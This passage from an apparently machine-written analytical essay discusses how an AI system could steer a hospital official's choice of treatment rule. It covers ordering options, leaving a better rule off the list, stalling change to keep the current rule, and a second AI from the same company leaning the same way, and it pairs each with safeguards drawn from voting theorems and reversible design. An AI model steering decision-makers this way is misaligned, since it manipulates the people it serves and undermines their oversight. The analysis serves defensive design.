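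The proof needs only one biased voter, so it applies to an official deciding alone. It also applies to an official with no value conflict, because the voters in this model have settled rankings. Suppose she ranks three rules A, B, C from best to worst, finds all three acceptable, and sees them in the order C, A, B. She approves C and A, then rejects B because seeing A has raised her standard. She has approved C and rejected B although she prefers B to C, and settling her values first would not have prevented this.

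The theorem applies only to approvals that people give one at a time and cannot take back. In the model, a voter always approves her favorite, whatever the order. A hospital could therefore avoid the effect by letting the official see every rule before naming the one she likes best, which she can do if her values are settled. Order affects approval voting most when everyone finds several options acceptable, and has no effect when each voter accepts only a favorite.

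Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove a second, more encouraging theorem: under a broad class of voting methods, a planner who knows nothing about the voters' preferences has no safe manipulation. They call a planner's order a safe manipulation if it never does worse than another order, whatever those preferences turn out to be, and sometimes does better. The methods in this class, which include ordinary approval voting, choose only among the options that everyone approves, if there are any, and let every option win if everyone approves them all.

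This gives the hospital a reason to keep the official's past decisions away from whoever orders the options. The protection has three weaknesses:

- A planner may not need to be safe. Someone willing to accept an occasional bad result could still use an order that usually helps.
- A little information can be enough. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that safe manipulation becomes possible in some situations once the planner knows only how many voters find each option acceptable, or how many rank each one first. The case in their proof for first-place counts is a mild one, since the planner makes everyone's favorite win outright when it might otherwise have tied.
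- The theorem is about approvals. When an official chooses sincerely among three rules in pairs, a system can still save its favorite for last without knowing anything about her.

A colleague who takes over the agenda gains the same power to influence the official's choice, and may also have a favorite rule. A second AI model might lean the same way as the first, particularly if the same company trained both. The hospital could divide the work so that one party drafts the descriptions, another orders them without seeing the official's record, and neither gains from her choice. The remedy in which a system learns what she would have said under a default plan of questions needs a similar division, because somebody has to write that plan.

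### Waiting, and choosing what she can undo

When the safeguards show a real conflict, the official may want to postpone the decision or choose an option she can reverse. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) describes a reversible design for AI assistants in virtual and augmented reality, in which the AI proposes an action and the person approves it and can undo it. In one example, an air traffic manager reviews a queue of AI-drafted routes and can reverse any clearance before it goes out. In another, a calendar asks for confirmation before its owner overrides planned rest days. Piumsomboon presents these as design patterns, and they are not evidence that people who can undo a decision are harder to steer.

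The theorems give some reason to expect it. The system led the official to D by preventing her from returning to B. If she could reopen any earlier choice, she would choose B over D as soon as someone asked her to compare them. The policy for preference gaps only stops her from accepting an option she ranks below one she has turned down, whereas a right to reverse lets her recover the better option. If her preferences form a cycle, though, she could keep reversing forever, from A to C to B and back to A. The hospital would then need to limit how often she could reopen the question, and anyone who knew when her last chance was coming could plan for it.

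Reversing the rule does not undo its effects, since patients who missed the treatment during a three-month trial of A may have died. A trial also gives A the early push that cannot backfire with a settled official. If she wants to learn about the rules without favoring one, she could try two of them at the same time at different sites, where the hospital network considers that fair to patients.

Waiting isn't neutral either, because some rule stays in force while she waits. If the system favors the current rule, it can delay any change just by making her two sets of answers disagree, which triggers the safeguard. The hospital could remove this advantage by setting an end date for the delay and either deciding beforehand which rule applies until then or choosing it by lot.

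### Rules that never reach the list, and the cost of checking

None of these safeguards helps much if the system decides which rules the official hears about. Suppose it lists A, C and D and leaves out B, which is better than D on all three of her values. D now ranks exactly where B did. Nothing on the list is better than D on every value, so the table gives her no reason to cross it out. Borda's and Copeland's methods both produce a three-way tie, and a random order gives D a one-in-three chance of being chosen. If she asks twice, she will learn that she has a conflict but not that a better rule exists, so she could follow every safeguard and still adopt D.

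Other people have to supply the rules missing from the list. The hospital could let doctors and patients add rules before she chooses. It could also publish her choice before it takes effect and invite anyone to propose a rule that is at least as good on every value and better on one. If she had chosen D, anyone who thought of B could show it was better without first resolving her conflict. But if C had been left off a list of A and B, nobody could challenge her choice this way, since C is better on some values and worse on others. An open list also lets the system's allies add copies of rules to split or swing a count, so somebody has to check the additions.

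Comparing every pair of rules takes time. Four rules make six pairs, whereas the official reached D after three questions. Fifteen rules make 105 pairs, and asking about each pair twice, at two minutes a question, would take seven hours. A tired official may start looking at only one value, in which case fatigue from the safeguard would have settled her conflict. Crossing out the plainly worse rules first would shorten the work, as would saving the full set of comparisons for decisions on which two short agendas disagree.

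The hospital can take more care in choosing a rule than in applying it. It might choose a rule once a year, and an extra month of comparisons then does little harm if an acceptable rule stays in force. A patient who needs the treatment tonight cannot wait a month, so the official needs a rule she has already adopted, even if she still has doubts about it.
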